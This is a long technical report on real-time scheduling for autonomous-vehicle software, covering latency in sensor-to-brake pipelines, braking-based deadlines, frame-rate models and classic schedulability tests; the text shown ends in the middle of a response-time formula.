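# Real-time scheduling and deadline guarantees in autonomous-vehicle software

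## Driving software, tasks and deadlines

An autonomous vehicle's software reads cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), works out what surrounds the vehicle, and sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes. It repeats this many times a second. The vehicle keeps moving during each pass, so a correct command can still come too late to help. Real-time scheduling means choosing which piece of software runs on which processor, and when, so that results arrive by a set time, called the deadline. A deadline guarantee is a claim that every result will arrive by its deadline.

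### One image, from shutter to brakes

Most driving software splits the work into stages. Autoware is an open-source driving system that many timing researchers use as their test bed. Its documentation, *Architecture design*, lists sensing, map, localisation, perception, planning, control and a vehicle interface. Commercial systems are similar. Cruise's *AV Compute*, written in 2023 when the company was operating driverless cars in San Francisco, adds separate stages for tracking nearby objects and predicting where they will go.

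Following a single camera image shows what each stage does and which hardware it runs on. In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) measured this path on a production driving computer whose camera exposes a frame every 33 ms. In a typical driving chip, an image signal processor (a circuit dedicated to this task) turns the camera's raw readings into a picture and writes it to memory. The rest of the measured path starts a new cycle every 100 ms, so it uses roughly one frame in three.

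Next, in the perception stage, neural networks detect vehicles, lanes and free road. These networks run on an accelerator, a processor specialised for certain computations. Saito and colleagues' computer uses a neural processing unit, while many other vehicles use a graphics processor (GPU). One network stage extracts features from each camera's picture, and another combines them with lidar and radar data into a single view from above. Ordinary processor cores (CPU cores) then track objects and lanes from frame to frame and add the results of minor jobs, such as reading road signs, that run on a second chip.

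Localisation, which establishes where the vehicle is, usually runs on CPU cores alongside perception. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) diagrams one Autoware configuration in which one program matches lidar scans against a map and another combines the result with motion-sensor readings, under a 20 ms deadline. The software does not use the camera image for this, but combines it with the position estimate at the planning stage, where it chooses a path. In Saito and colleagues' computer, a CPU core runs the planner and the neural processing unit does the planner's heavy arithmetic. The planner outputs a five-second trajectory of 50 points spaced 0.1 s apart.

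Control is a much smaller calculation that runs more often, every 30 ms in the Autoware configuration. A CPU core compares the trajectory with the vehicle's actual motion and computes steering and braking commands. In the final stage, actuation, the vehicle's own control units steer the wheels and apply the brakes.

Saito and colleagues measured an average of 296 ms from camera shutter to planner output, against a budget of 350 ms. That is nearly three 100 ms cycles, so work on successive images overlaps. The computer produces a new plan ten times a second, each based on an image about 0.3 s old.

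Calculation accounts for only part of such delays. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports that a full-size vehicle running Autoware took an average of 521.91 ms to get from perception to decision, before any actuation. Passing messages between stages took 369.45 ms, about 70% of the total, because the middleware, the software layer that carries data between programs, repeatedly repackaged and copied large images and lidar scans. Replacing it with a simpler shared-memory scheme on the critical paths cut the average to 290.26 ms, with the same processors and driving algorithms.

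The processors also slow one another down by competing for memory. Each main chip in Saito and colleagues' computer has eight CPU cores and a neural processing unit, all sharing one 24 GB memory. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* describes a similar arrangement in Orin, a chip with 12 CPU cores, a GPU, a deep-learning accelerator, vision accelerators and an image signal processor. By NVIDIA's figures, the newer Thor chip has about four times Orin's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed but only a third more memory bandwidth, so a program may have to wait for data even when a processor is free. Dividing work among the accelerators is a separate scheduling problem.

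End-to-end driving removes most of the stages. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) defines it as using one neural network to produce control outputs directly from raw sensor data. Production systems are combining the two approaches. Saito and colleagues run a learned planner, which computes a trajectory directly from a bird's-eye view, alongside the staged planner in the same cycle. The vehicle normally follows the learned planner's trajectory, while the staged planner checks it against the route and the traffic rules. Autoware 2.0 likewise adds AI planning alongside its rule-based software. These designs still have deadlines, since a single network also has to finish before its image is too old, and running two planners at once increases the computing load.

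### The vocabulary of real-time computing

A small invented example is enough to define the terms. One CPU core runs three pieces of driving software:

| Task | Worst-case execution time | Period | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 ms | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Camera processing | 10 ms | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Planning | 30 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |

Real vehicles run far more than this and do most camera processing on accelerators. Each main chip in Saito and colleagues' computer, for example, hosts over 50 software components. But the camera and planning periods match that computer's rates.

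A *task* is a piece of software that runs repeatedly, and a *job* is one of its runs. A job's *release* is the moment it becomes ready to run, though it may then have to wait. The *period*, written T, is the time between the releases of successive jobs of a task. It is often set by a sensor's frame rate. For example, a camera that delivers a picture every 33 ms requires a camera-processing job every 33 ms.

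The *deadline*, D, is the time by which a job, or a whole chain of jobs, must finish. For a single job, engineers usually measure it from the job's release. In the example each deadline equals the period, so a job has to finish before the next one is released. Florida State University's *Reference Model for Real-Time Systems* calls this the implicit deadline model. The model is convenient, but a safety requirement may well demand a shorter deadline.

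*Worst-case execution time* (WCET), C, is the longest a job can take when it has the processor to itself. *Response time*, R, is the time from a job's release to its completion, including waiting for other jobs. Torroni (2013), in *Real-Time Operating Systems M*, a set of university lecture slides, gives it as

R = f − a

for a job released at time a and finished at time f. The job is on time if R ≤ D. Suppose a control job becomes ready at 40 ms, waits 3 ms for the core and then runs for 2 ms. It finishes at 45 ms, so its response time is 5 ms although its execution time is only 2 ms. Much of scheduling theory is about bounding that wait.

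If the core is free when the next control job is released, that job finishes 2 ms after its release instead of 5 ms. Both jobs are on time, but the commands are no longer evenly spaced. *Jitter* is this variation in when a job starts or finishes from one period to the next. Torroni measures it as the largest delay after release minus the smallest, which is 3 ms for these two jobs. Jitter matters to control engineers because their calculations often assume commands at regular intervals.

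*Preemption* means interrupting a running job so that a more urgent one can run. A planning job lasts up to 30 ms, as long as three control periods, so there is a clear case for letting control jobs interrupt it. But switching jobs takes time on the core, and the more urgent job may push the interrupted job's data out of the cache, the small, fast memory beside the core.

*Utilisation* is the share of a processor's time that a set of tasks needs, the sum of execution time divided by period:

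U = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ

Control contributes 2/10, or 20%. Schedulability tests use figures like these to decide whether every job will be on time.

The execution time is the least certain number in the table. Torroni points out that each job works on different data and can take a different path through the program, and that even with identical data the time depends on what the cache holds and how often other jobs interrupt. Engineers choose a task's period, but they have to find out its worst-case execution time, which depends on the software and hardware.

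### What happens when a deadline passes

Deadlines also differ in the consequences of missing them. Buttazzo's standard textbook *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems* (2011) calls a task hard if a late result may be catastrophic, firm if a late result is useless but harmless, and soft if a late result still has some value. These categories don't depend on the length of the deadline. An emergency braking command is hard. Displaying a video frame on a passenger's screen is firm, since it is better to skip the frame than to show it late, and responding to a dashboard button is soft.

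Perception is harder to classify this way. Buttazzo lists data fusion and image processing among the typical hard real-time activities. Yet one late camera result may do no harm if the next arrives on time, while several late results in a row leave the vehicle driving on outdated information about the road. Yano and Azumi argue that nobody can rule out occasional missed deadlines on the powerful processors these vehicles need, and that a miss must therefore be judged together with the vehicle's response.

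### Why a low average is not a guarantee

Buttazzo distinguishes real-time computing, where the aim is to meet the timing requirement of each task, from fast computing, where the aim is to shorten the average response time of a set of tasks. People often confuse the two, but a short average response time doesn't guarantee that every task will meet its deadline.

Two invented traces illustrate the same point. Each lists how many milliseconds a computer took to go from image to command on ten successive runs, with a deadline of 100 ms.

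| | Ten successive runs (ms) | Average | Slowest | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 40, 42, 38, 41, 39, 40, 43, 37, 40, 160 | 52 ms | 160 ms | 1 |
| Computer B | 88, 91, 90, 89, 92, 90, 87, 91, 90, 92 | 90 ms | 92 ms | 0 |

Computer A is much faster on average and usually finishes in less than half the time allowed, but it misses its deadline in one of ten runs. If a child steps into the road during that run, its speed on the other nine doesn't help. Computer B is slower but meets the deadline in all ten runs. Even so, ten runs under 100 ms don't guarantee that the eleventh will also be under 100 ms.

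Measured systems also have long latency tails. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports on a small model car that drove itself around a printed track. Over 528 frames, the median time from image capture to motor signal was 59.5 ms, but at least one frame took 308 ms, about five times as long. The neural network accounted for only 2.5 ms of the median, and most of the rest was spent moving data. On full-size vehicles, Cruise found that latency varied widely within a single driving scenario, largely because the number of objects to track kept changing. It also noted that slow runs increase contention for the same hardware, which can cause further delays.

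Saito and colleagues measured an average latency of 296 ms with a standard deviation of 15 ms, which puts the 350 ms budget 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the latencies were normally distributed, about one cycle in 6,000 would still run over, or roughly one every ten minutes at ten cycles a second, but nobody has shown that they are. The measurements come from stationary, defined scenarios, and Saito and colleagues expect more variation in heavier traffic.

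More testing reduces the doubt but cannot remove it. Buttazzo recalls that a timing bug delayed the first flight of the space shuttle after intensive tests had failed to reveal it. The fault occurred only if there was a brief overload while one of the redundant computers was starting up, and later analysis put the chance of that at 1 in 67. A driving computer meets a far wider range of conditions than a computer starting up, and no test programme can reproduce them all.

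A faster processor can cause a set of tasks to miss deadlines it would meet on a slower one. Torroni cites a 2006 theorem of Buttazzo's showing that this can happen when jobs cannot preempt one another, or when they share data that only one may use at a time. If one job finishes early, a long, unimportant job can start just before an urgent one arrives, and the urgent job then has to wait.

### The five premises of a deadline guarantee

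A guarantee that a vehicle will always act in time is therefore an argument with five premises, and measurements are only part of the evidence for it.

1. *The deadline is short enough for safety.* This is false if the vehicle can meet every deadline and still, at the speed it is travelling, act too late to stop.
2. *No task runs longer than its stated bound.* A street more crowded than any the engineers measured could push a job past its supposed worst case.
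3. *Given those bounds, every task and every sensor-to-actuator chain finishes in time.* This fails if the tasks together ask too much of a processor, or if each task is on time but the waits between them make the whole chain late.
4. *The hardware and system software behave as the analysis assumes.* They do not if, for example, a GPU slows the CPU cores by crowding the shared memory, or the middleware runs threads of its own that the analysis left out.
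5. *If something still overruns, the vehicle notices and reaches a safe state in time.* A monitor that reports the miss only when there is no room left to brake makes this false, and so does a fallback that has to wait for the same overloaded processor.

Yano and Azumi consider absolute timing guarantees impractical on current driving hardware. They argue that a single fixed bound on execution time is far too pessimistic, while adding a safety margin to the longest measured run can still underestimate the true worst case. If they are right, much depends on the fifth premise, which usually takes the form of a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a fallback such as a controlled stop when normal driving cannot continue.

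Saito and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave much of the argument open. They treat the 350 ms budget as a production target and do not derive it, and they give no strict upper bound on execution time for the step that merges sensor data. They name formal real-time analysis as the natural next step.

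## Where the deadlines come from: stopping distance and sensor frame rate

A deadline guarantee supports safety only if the deadline is short enough. How short it must be depends on how fast the vehicle is going, how hard it can brake and how far away it can detect an obstacle. Many of the deadlines engineers use, however, come from the sensors, which deliver new data at a fixed rate whether or not the computer has finished processing the old data.

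### A latency limit from braking

PerceptIn, a company that built small autonomous shuttles, published both a model of the limit and measurements to put into it. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, add up the distance a vehicle covers between sensing an object and coming to rest. For a vehicle at speed v that brakes with deceleration a, they require

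(T_comp + T_data + T_mech) × v + v²/2a ≤ D

T_comp is the time the computer takes to turn sensor data into a command. T_data is the time to send that command over the vehicle's internal network, T_mech is the time before the brakes start to act, and D is the distance to the object when the vehicle senses it. The vehicle keeps its full speed during the three delays and then covers v²/2a while braking. Solving for the computing time gives the deadline:

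T_comp ≤ (D − v²/2a)/v − T_data − T_mech

PerceptIn's shuttles typically travel at 5.6 m/s (about 20 km/h) and brake at 4 m/s², so braking alone takes 3.9 m. Before the brakes act, the computer takes 164 ms on average, the network about 1 ms and the mechanical parts about 19 ms. The shuttle travels 1.0 m during this delay, so it stops after about 5 m in total. In the slowest run that Yu and colleagues measured, computing took 740 ms. The shuttle would then travel 4.3 m before braking and stop after 8.2 m. (They report 8.3 m, which is the total if the braking distance is first rounded up to 4 m.) The shuttle can therefore stop before reaching an object 6 m away on an average run, but not on the slowest one.

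The formula allows 173 ms of computing for an object sensed at 5 m and none for one sensed at 3.9 m. PerceptIn gets closer to the 3.9 m limit with a separate path that runs directly from radar and sonar to the brakes.

The same sum at motorway speed looks rather different. The right-hand column below assumes 30 m/s (108 km/h) and keeps PerceptIn's delays and braking.

| | 5.6 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
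| Braking alone | 3.9 m | 112.5 m |
| Travel before braking, average run (184 ms in all) | 1.0 m | 5.5 m |
| Travel before braking, slowest run (760 ms in all) | 4.3 m | 22.8 m |
| Stopping distance, average run | 5.0 m | 118.0 m |
| Stopping distance, slowest run | 8.2 m | 135.3 m |

On the motorway, the vehicle needs 17 m more to stop on the slowest run than on the average one. Delay makes up only 17% of the stopping distance on the slowest run, compared with about half at shuttle speed. The rest is braking, so the deadline is very sensitive to the assumptions about grip and detection range. If the vehicle senses a stationary lorry at 150 m, the computer has 1.23 s, but at 120 m it has only 230 ms. If a wet road cuts the deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s², braking alone takes the full 150 m and leaves no time for computation.

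The model therefore produces a different deadline for each combination of speed, grip and detection distance. An engineer who wants a single deadline has to base it on the worst combination the vehicle is allowed to operate in, and make the vehicle slow down when conditions are worse.

He and Shi put their middleware's saving in these terms: it shortens an emergency stop from 40 mph by 4.14 m.

*Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) derives a deadline this way and then tests it. The vehicles pool their sensor data on a nearby computer and receive back a shared picture of the road. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), a vehicle travels about 4 m in 300 ms, so a picture that old leaves it 4 m less to brake for something crossing its path. The paper therefore sets the limit at 300 ms. In closed-loop tests, where the vehicle's actions affect what it meets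 next, nearly every run succeeded with delays up to 280 ms, and success dropped sharply past 320 ms. Subtracting about 130 ms for the network and related steps leaves 170 ms for computing, and the paper sets a target of 130 ms to allow for jitter. It calls this target "a controller knob, not a safety claim", a distinction that few published deadlines make so clearly.

### Keeping up with the camera

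A camera running at 30 frames a second releases a job every 33.3 ms. This period sets the required throughput, the number of frames the computer must complete each second. It is not a deadline for the whole path from image to brakes, because it doesn't limit latency, the time a single frame takes from start to finish.

PerceptIn's software is pipelined, so its sensing, perception and planning stages work on different frames at the same time. Each stage can therefore run between 10 and 30 times a second, even though a frame takes 164 ms on average to pass through all of them. Yu and colleagues set a separate throughput requirement of ten commands a second, so that the vehicle steers and brakes smoothly, and note that it is easier to meet than the latency requirement.

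However, a pipeline can process frames only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose one stage needs 40 ms per frame and the camera delivers 30 frames a second. Those frames require 1,200 ms of work, so the stage falls 200 ms further behind every second. After ten seconds, a new image waits two seconds in the queue before the stage starts on it.

The usual remedy is to drop frames. If the stage always takes the newest image and discards any it has missed, it skips every sixth frame and processes 25 a second. No result is more than about 67 ms old when it leaves the stage. A stage that occasionally overruns can catch up later if its average processing time stays below the frame period and the system can tolerate the delay.

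Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recorded the timing of every sensor frame during real driving by a fleet run by the self-driving company Pony.ai (*Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). The lidar produced a scan every 100 ms. Once lidar processing took longer than that, the whole system's response time rose much more steeply, because each late scan delayed the ones behind it and the other programs waiting for its results.

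One way to prevent a backlog is to slow the camera down. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) recommends this for roadside cameras. If the slowest image takes 200 ms to process, the camera should deliver at most five images a second. Another way is to process only some of the frames. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) argues that a vehicle need not process all 30 frames a second because consecutive frames are very similar, though they differ more when the vehicle steers sharply. In both cases, engineers change the frame period to suit the computer, but they could not change a limit set by braking distance in this way.

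### The time before computing starts

Yu and colleagues measure time from the moment the vehicle senses an object, which leaves out any delay before the camera captures it. An object that appears just after one frame is not captured until the next, which is up to 33 ms later at 30 frames a second and up to 100 ms later at 10. At motorway speed, the vehicle travels 3 m in 100 ms.

The rate at which the computer uses frames matters here. Saito and colleagues' computer uses only about one frame in three, so nearly 100 ms can pass between an event and the next frame it uses. Adding the average of 296 ms from shutter to plan gives about 0.4 s before the brakes receive a command, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 12 m.

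The next steps are exposure and readout (the transfer of the image out of the sensor). Yu and colleagues found that both take a constant time, so engineers can get their durations from the camera's specification. The image signal processor's time varied by about 10 ms, and by the time a frame reached the application, the variation could be as much as 100 ms. Sensing made up almost half of PerceptIn's computing latency, while planning took only 3 ms on average.

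### Where the 100 ms target comes from

Papers on driving computers often give a target of 100 ms at 10 frames a second. Lin, Zhang and colleagues made an influential early statement of it in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (2018). They admitted that the real requirement was "still largely undefined" and offered a comparison with human drivers instead.

"The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving: Constraints and Acceleration" argues that an autonomous vehicle should react faster than a person, so it should process a traffic situation within 100 ms and take in a new frame at least every 100 ms. According to the studies it cites, drivers take 600 ms to react when they expect an interruption and 850 ms when they don't. A typical driver avoiding an accident takes 0.96 s to release the accelerator and 2.2 s to reach full braking. The fastest possible human action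 takes 100 to 150 ms. The paper says both limits agree with publications by Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and the latency limit also agrees with a design by the online school Udacity. It argues that the latency limit should hold for the slowest runs too, such as the 99.99th percentile.

This paper's derivation of a safety deadline is weak because it ignores speed, braking and detection distance. The 100 to 150 ms figure comes from a 1985 article on human-computer interaction and a 1996 article on the human visual system. By the paper's own figures, real drivers take at least four times as long, and a computer that took 500 ms would still react faster than an alert driver.

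A system that meets both parts of the target can still take almost 200 ms to react. If frames arrive every 100 ms and processing takes 100 ms, an event just after one frame isn't captured until the next, almost 100 ms later, and the command follows 100 ms after that.

In the braking model, the 100 ms target is too strict in some situations and insufficient in others. PerceptIn's shuttle misses it by 64 ms on average and can still stop within 5 m. At 30 m/s, those 64 ms account for 1.9 m of the 118 m stopping distance. If a pedestrian steps out closer than the braking distance, meeting the target will not prevent the collision, though it would reduce the impact speed. The target is sensible for a designer who doesn't yet know the vehicle's speed or sensors, but it isn't evidence for the first premise.

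### Judging each frame by the room left to brake

The Pony.ai study uses near-accidents to connect computing time with safety. Zhao and colleagues collected data from more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving over three months. In one near-accident, an SUV drove fast through a junction that the test vehicle was about to enter. The computer recognised the SUV within one lidar interval, and the vehicle braked hard. They say a slightly slower response would have led to a collision.

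The response time that mattered at that junction was the one for those particular frames, at that speed and distance, and a three-month average does not show it. Zhao and colleagues argue that tail latency, maximum latency and counts of missed deadlines are also misleading, because they don't account for what was happening on the road when the delay occurred.

Their alternative, the safety score, starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Mobileye published for keeping a safe distance. RSS assumes that the vehicle may go on accelerating until it responds. If its greatest acceleration is p, its braking deceleration is b and its response time is t, the distance it needs is

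d_min = αt² + βt + γ

where α = p/2 + p²/2b, β = v + vp/b and γ = v²/2b. (This leaves out the motion of the other vehicle and any extra margin.) With p = 0 the formula reduces to PerceptIn's. With p at 2 m/s² and b at 4 m/s², each second of delay at 30 m/s costs over 45 m, compared with 30 m in PerceptIn's model.

If the obstacle is at distance d, there is a response time θ at which d_min exactly equals d. That is the deadline for that moment. The score is

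σ × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)] if t < θ, and η × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)] otherwise

The bracketed term is d − d_min, the spare distance in metres. For PerceptIn's shuttle and an object at 5 m, it is about +0.05 m on an average run and −3.2 m on the slowest. The user chooses the weights σ and η. Zhao and colleagues set η higher than σ, for example 0.1 against 0.05, because most of the emergencies in their road tests happened when t exceeded θ, and being faster than necessary added little safety.

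To show that the choice of measure matters, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Score*, compared five ways of dividing Pony.ai's programs between CPU and GPU. In the company's simulator, the first plan had the best safety score, the second the best tail latency, the third the best average latency and the fourth the best maximum latency. These results show that the measures disagree, but not that the safety score is the right one to use, since the plan with the best score is best only by that measure. Better evidence for the score would be agreement with the simulator's collision probabilities, which the 2019 paper reports, but the comparison of the five plans includes only the four measures.

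The criticism is strongest against averages and percentiles. A proven upper bound on response time is harder to dismiss, because if it is shorter than the smallest θ the vehicle will ever meet, every frame is processed in time whatever the traffic. But θ can fall to zero when something appears at close range, so someone has to decide which situations the guarantee covers. The score does not settle that choice, and Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that it does not draw a line between safe and unsafe.

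### The lowest safe frame rate

*Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022) turns the braking calculation into a frame rate. Its model, developed at Harvard and NVIDIA, estimates the minimum number of frames per second each camera must process for the vehicle to avoid a collision.

It considers each nearby road user in turn and tries out a latency l. The vehicle's reaction time is then

t_r = l + K(l − l₀)

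where l₀ is the system's current latency and K is the number of frames the perception software needs to confirm that an object is real. Hsiao and colleagues use K = 5. During the reaction time the vehicle keeps its present acceleration and travels a distance d_e1, and then it brakes hard and travels d_e2. The latency is tolerable if at some later moment both of these hold:

d_e1 + d_e2 ≤ C1 × s_n

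0 ≤ v_en ≤ C2 × v_an

Here s_n is the distance from where the vehicle is now to where the other road user will be at that moment, and v_en and v_an are the speeds of the vehicle and the road user then. In other words, the vehicle has not reached the other road user and is no longer gaining on it. C1 and C2 are safety margins, both set to 0.9. The model assumes braking of at least 4.9 m/s².

The search starts with a latency l of one second and lowers it in steps of 33 ms until both conditions hold. If the prediction software predicts several paths for a road user, the model computes a latency for each path and combines the results. The camera's required frame rate is one divided by the shortest tolerable latency among the road users in its view.

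If a vehicle is travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) toward a stationary obstacle 50 m away, the safety margin leaves 45 m of usable distance. Braking takes 32.7 m, and the remaining 12.3 m allow 0.69 s of reaction time. If the camera currently runs at 30 frames a second, the longest tolerable latency per frame, l, is about 142 ms, or seven frames a second. Fewer than two frames a second would be enough if the software didn't have to confirm an object over several frames, so confirmation accounts for most of the required rate in this example.

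Hsiao and colleagues tested the model on NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road. They ran each scenario at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second, ten times per rate, to find the rate above which the vehicle never collided. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane. The last column gives the model's highest estimate, at any moment, of the total frame rate needed from the three cameras studied, which together deliver 90 frames a second.

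| Scenario | Speed (mph) | Collision-free above (frames/s) | Model's estimate (frames/s) | Peak total for three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-out | 20 | 2 | 4–7 | 11 |
| Fast cut-out | 40 | 6 | 6.5–11.7 | 32 |
| Cut-in | 70 | far below 1 | 3.9–7.3 | 11 |
| Close cut-in | 60 | 3 | 4.4–6.9 | 9 |
| Close cut-in on a curve | 40 | 3 | 4.6–7.1 | 11 |
| Following a vehicle that brakes to a stop | 70 | far below 1 | 2–8 | 32 |
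| Front and right activity 1 | 40 | far below 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Front and right activity 2 | 40 | far below 1 | 2–3.4 | 7 |
| Front and right activity 3 | 60 | far below 1 | 2–6.6 | 10 |

The estimates were always above the rate actually needed, and the total never exceeded 32 of 90 frames, or 36%. This is good evidence that 30 frames a second per camera was far more than these scenarios needed. It is weaker evidence for running each camera at its own minimum, because the test system could only run all cameras at the same rate, so the 36% is a sum of estimates that was not tested in a drive.

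Hsiao and colleagues also assume that the perception software has found every relevant object and located it correctly. They leave perception errors, hidden areas and undetected objects to future work. This is the most serious gap for a safety deadline. Their model allows a camera to drop to one frame a second when nobody is in view. A child who then runs out from behind a van could go unseen for a second, during which a vehicle at 40 mph travels 18 m.

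The model also converts tolerable latency to a frame rate by dividing one by the latency, which assumes that the computer finishes each frame before starting the next. A pipelined computer doesn't. If a situation tolerates 167 ms, the model requires six frames a second. Saito and colleagues' computer would meet that requirement with ten cycles a second, even though each plan takes nearly 300 ms. Engineers therefore have to check a pipelined vehicle's latency directly.

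### Whether a frame period is a safety deadline

Round figures such as 100 ms are still in use. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model that writes out its reasoning, reports 99 ms per inference and describes 100 ms as the typical real-time requirement. According to Yano and Azumi, a 100 ms timer drives perception in Autoware. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) gives every program a period of 100 ms because its lidar typically runs at 10 scans a second.

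Camera frame rates are just as flexible. *Hyperspectral Sensors and Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of cameras that record many more colour bands than ordinary ones, says that driver assistance typically needs 25 to 30 frames a second. It accepts 20 because of the limits of current hyperspectral technology, although such limits could not justify relaxing a braking distance.

Many of the newest models take far longer than 100 ms on the hardware that other researchers use. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 704 ms for Alpamayo 1 and cut it to 155 ms. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) timed eleven driving networks on an idle workstation GPU. The three older designs took 63 to 69 ms and a 2025 design took 85 ms. The other seven, built on language or video generation, took between 485 ms and 4 s. These times cover only inference, so Huang and colleagues treat them as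 a lower bound that can rule a model out but cannot show that it is fast enough. When they measured the full delay from camera to plan on a real vehicle, the two highest-scoring models missed the deadline, and neither completed a trip.

Carmakers publish less. XPeng announced in August 2026 that its new driving model responds 300% faster, according to the Chinese news report *小鹏给智驾加上“时间记忆”* (王, 2026). Nobody can use that percentage in a braking model without a starting figure in milliseconds.

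The harm a late result does depends partly on what the vehicle does while it waits. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (Weng and Yun, 2026) describes simulated urban drives in which the vehicle kept applying its last command until the next one was ready. With delays up to 100 ms, it completed at least 91% of its routes. At 200 ms, it completed at most 8%, and collisions occurred in at least 83% of the runs. From 100 ms upwards, the experiment lengthened the control period along with the delay, so although performance appeared to drop sharply at about 150 ms, the crashes could come from old information, infrequent commands or both.

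*Beyond Planning* (2026) varies the perception rate while holding the latency at 0.1 s. When the vehicle held each command until the next perception result, its driving collapsed at five results a second. When a fast control path computed new commands between results, in under 0.5 ms each, the driving score hardly changed with the perception rate.

Huang and colleagues' rules account for this difference. If the vehicle holds its last command, the deadline is the control period. If it follows its last plan while correcting for its current position and speed, it has a separate, possibly longer deadline that engineers have to determine by driving.

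A frame period is an engineering convention. It sets a real deadline for any stage that must process every frame, and missing it repeatedly builds a backlog that can become dangerous. But a vehicle can process every frame on schedule and still stop too late, because the whole chain takes several periods. Even a vehicle that skips two frames in three can stop in time. To show that a vehicle can stop in time, engineers have to start from its speed, braking and detection distance and work back to the software. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the physical space and cyber space of autonomous systems more closely*, propose automating that last step. They argue that a system can be on time according to ordinary scheduling theory but too slow for the physical world, and they use an optimisation program to choose timing parameters so that a system that meets its deadlines is also fast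 enough physically.

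## Proving that tasks on one processor or several meet their deadlines

Once engineers have a deadline and an execution-time bound for every task, they must show that the processors can run all the tasks on time. A task is *schedulable* under a given scheduling rule if its worst-case response time is no longer than its deadline, and a set of tasks is schedulable if every task in it is. *A Survey of Hard Real-Time Scheduling for Multiprocessor Systems* (Davis and Burns, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of test. A sufficient test passes only schedulable sets but may fail some of them, while an exact test passes every schedulable set and no others. Passing either kind of test guarantees the deadlines only if the software behaves as the test assumes.

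### Fixed priorities or the earliest deadline

Much of the theory goes back to 1973, when Liu and Layland, in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, analysed two scheduling rules for a single processor. They assumed that:

- every task with a hard deadline is periodic
- each job must finish before the next job of the same task is released
- tasks are independent, so no job waits for another task's result
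- a task's run time is constant, or at least has a known maximum that includes the cost of preemption
- any other work, such as failure recovery, has no hard deadline of its own.

Under the first rule, each task has a fixed priority, and the processor always runs the highest-priority job that is ready. *Rate-monotonic* scheduling gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods, regardless of their importance. In this report's running example, control (2 ms every 10 ms) has the highest priority, followed by camera processing (10 ms every 33 ms) and then planning (30 ms every 100 ms).

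Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed priority order meets all the deadlines, the rate-monotonic order does too. Suppose a task with a long period ranks just above one with a short period, and both are always on time. The short-period task finishes within its own period even after waiting for the other, so that period has time for both, and swapping their ranks makes neither late. Repeated swaps produce the rate-monotonic order. When deadlines are shorter than periods, the same result holds for ranking tasks by deadline, shortest first.

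The other rule, *earliest deadline first* (EDF), compares jobs instead of tasks. It runs the ready job with the nearest deadline, so a planning job that is nearly due can run before a camera job that has just arrived. Linux includes a scheduler of this type.

Liu and Layland also worked out how much of the processor each rule can safely use. With n tasks under rate-monotonic priorities, every deadline is met if

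U ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

This bound is 0.83 for two tasks and 0.78 for three, and it approaches 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. In the worst case for two tasks, one needs 4.14 ms every 10 ms and the other needs 5.86 ms every 14.14 ms. When both start together, the longer-period task finishes just as the other task's second job arrives, and that job takes up the rest of the longer period. If either task needed any more time, the longer-period task would miss its deadline, even though the processor is only 83% busy. If each period is a multiple of all the shorter ones, the tasks can use the whole processor.

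Under EDF the condition is U ≤ 1, and it is exact. Liu and Layland showed that the processor cannot have been idle in the period leading up to a first missed deadline. If it was busy throughout with jobs due by that deadline and still did not finish them in time, the tasks required more than 100% of its time.

In one example, three tasks have periods of 3, 4 and 5 time units, and the first two each need 1 unit of processor time per period. Under rate-monotonic priorities, the third task can use at most 1 unit per period if all deadlines are to be met, which gives a processor utilisation of 78.3%. Earliest-deadline-first (EDF) scheduling lets it use about 2.08 units, which raises utilisation to 100%.

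### An exact test for fixed priorities

The running example has a utilisation of 0.80, which is above the three-task bound of 0.78. The bound is only a sufficient test, so the tasks may still meet their deadlines. To find out whether they do, engineers calculate each task's worst-case response time.

The calculation starts from the worst case. Liu and Layland proved that a job waits longest when it is released at the same moment as a job of every higher-priority task. Suppose a planning job is released at time 0 and the first camera job to interrupt it arrives at 5 ms. If all the camera jobs came 5 ms earlier, planning would finish no sooner, and one more camera job might arrive before it finished. The same argument applies to control jobs. So if all tasks meet their deadlines after a simultaneous release, they always will.

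Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, give the calculation in the form that engineers still use, and credit an earlier version to Joseph and Pandya (1986), in *Finding Response Times in a Real-Time System*. For a task with execution time C, the worst-case response time R satisfies

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

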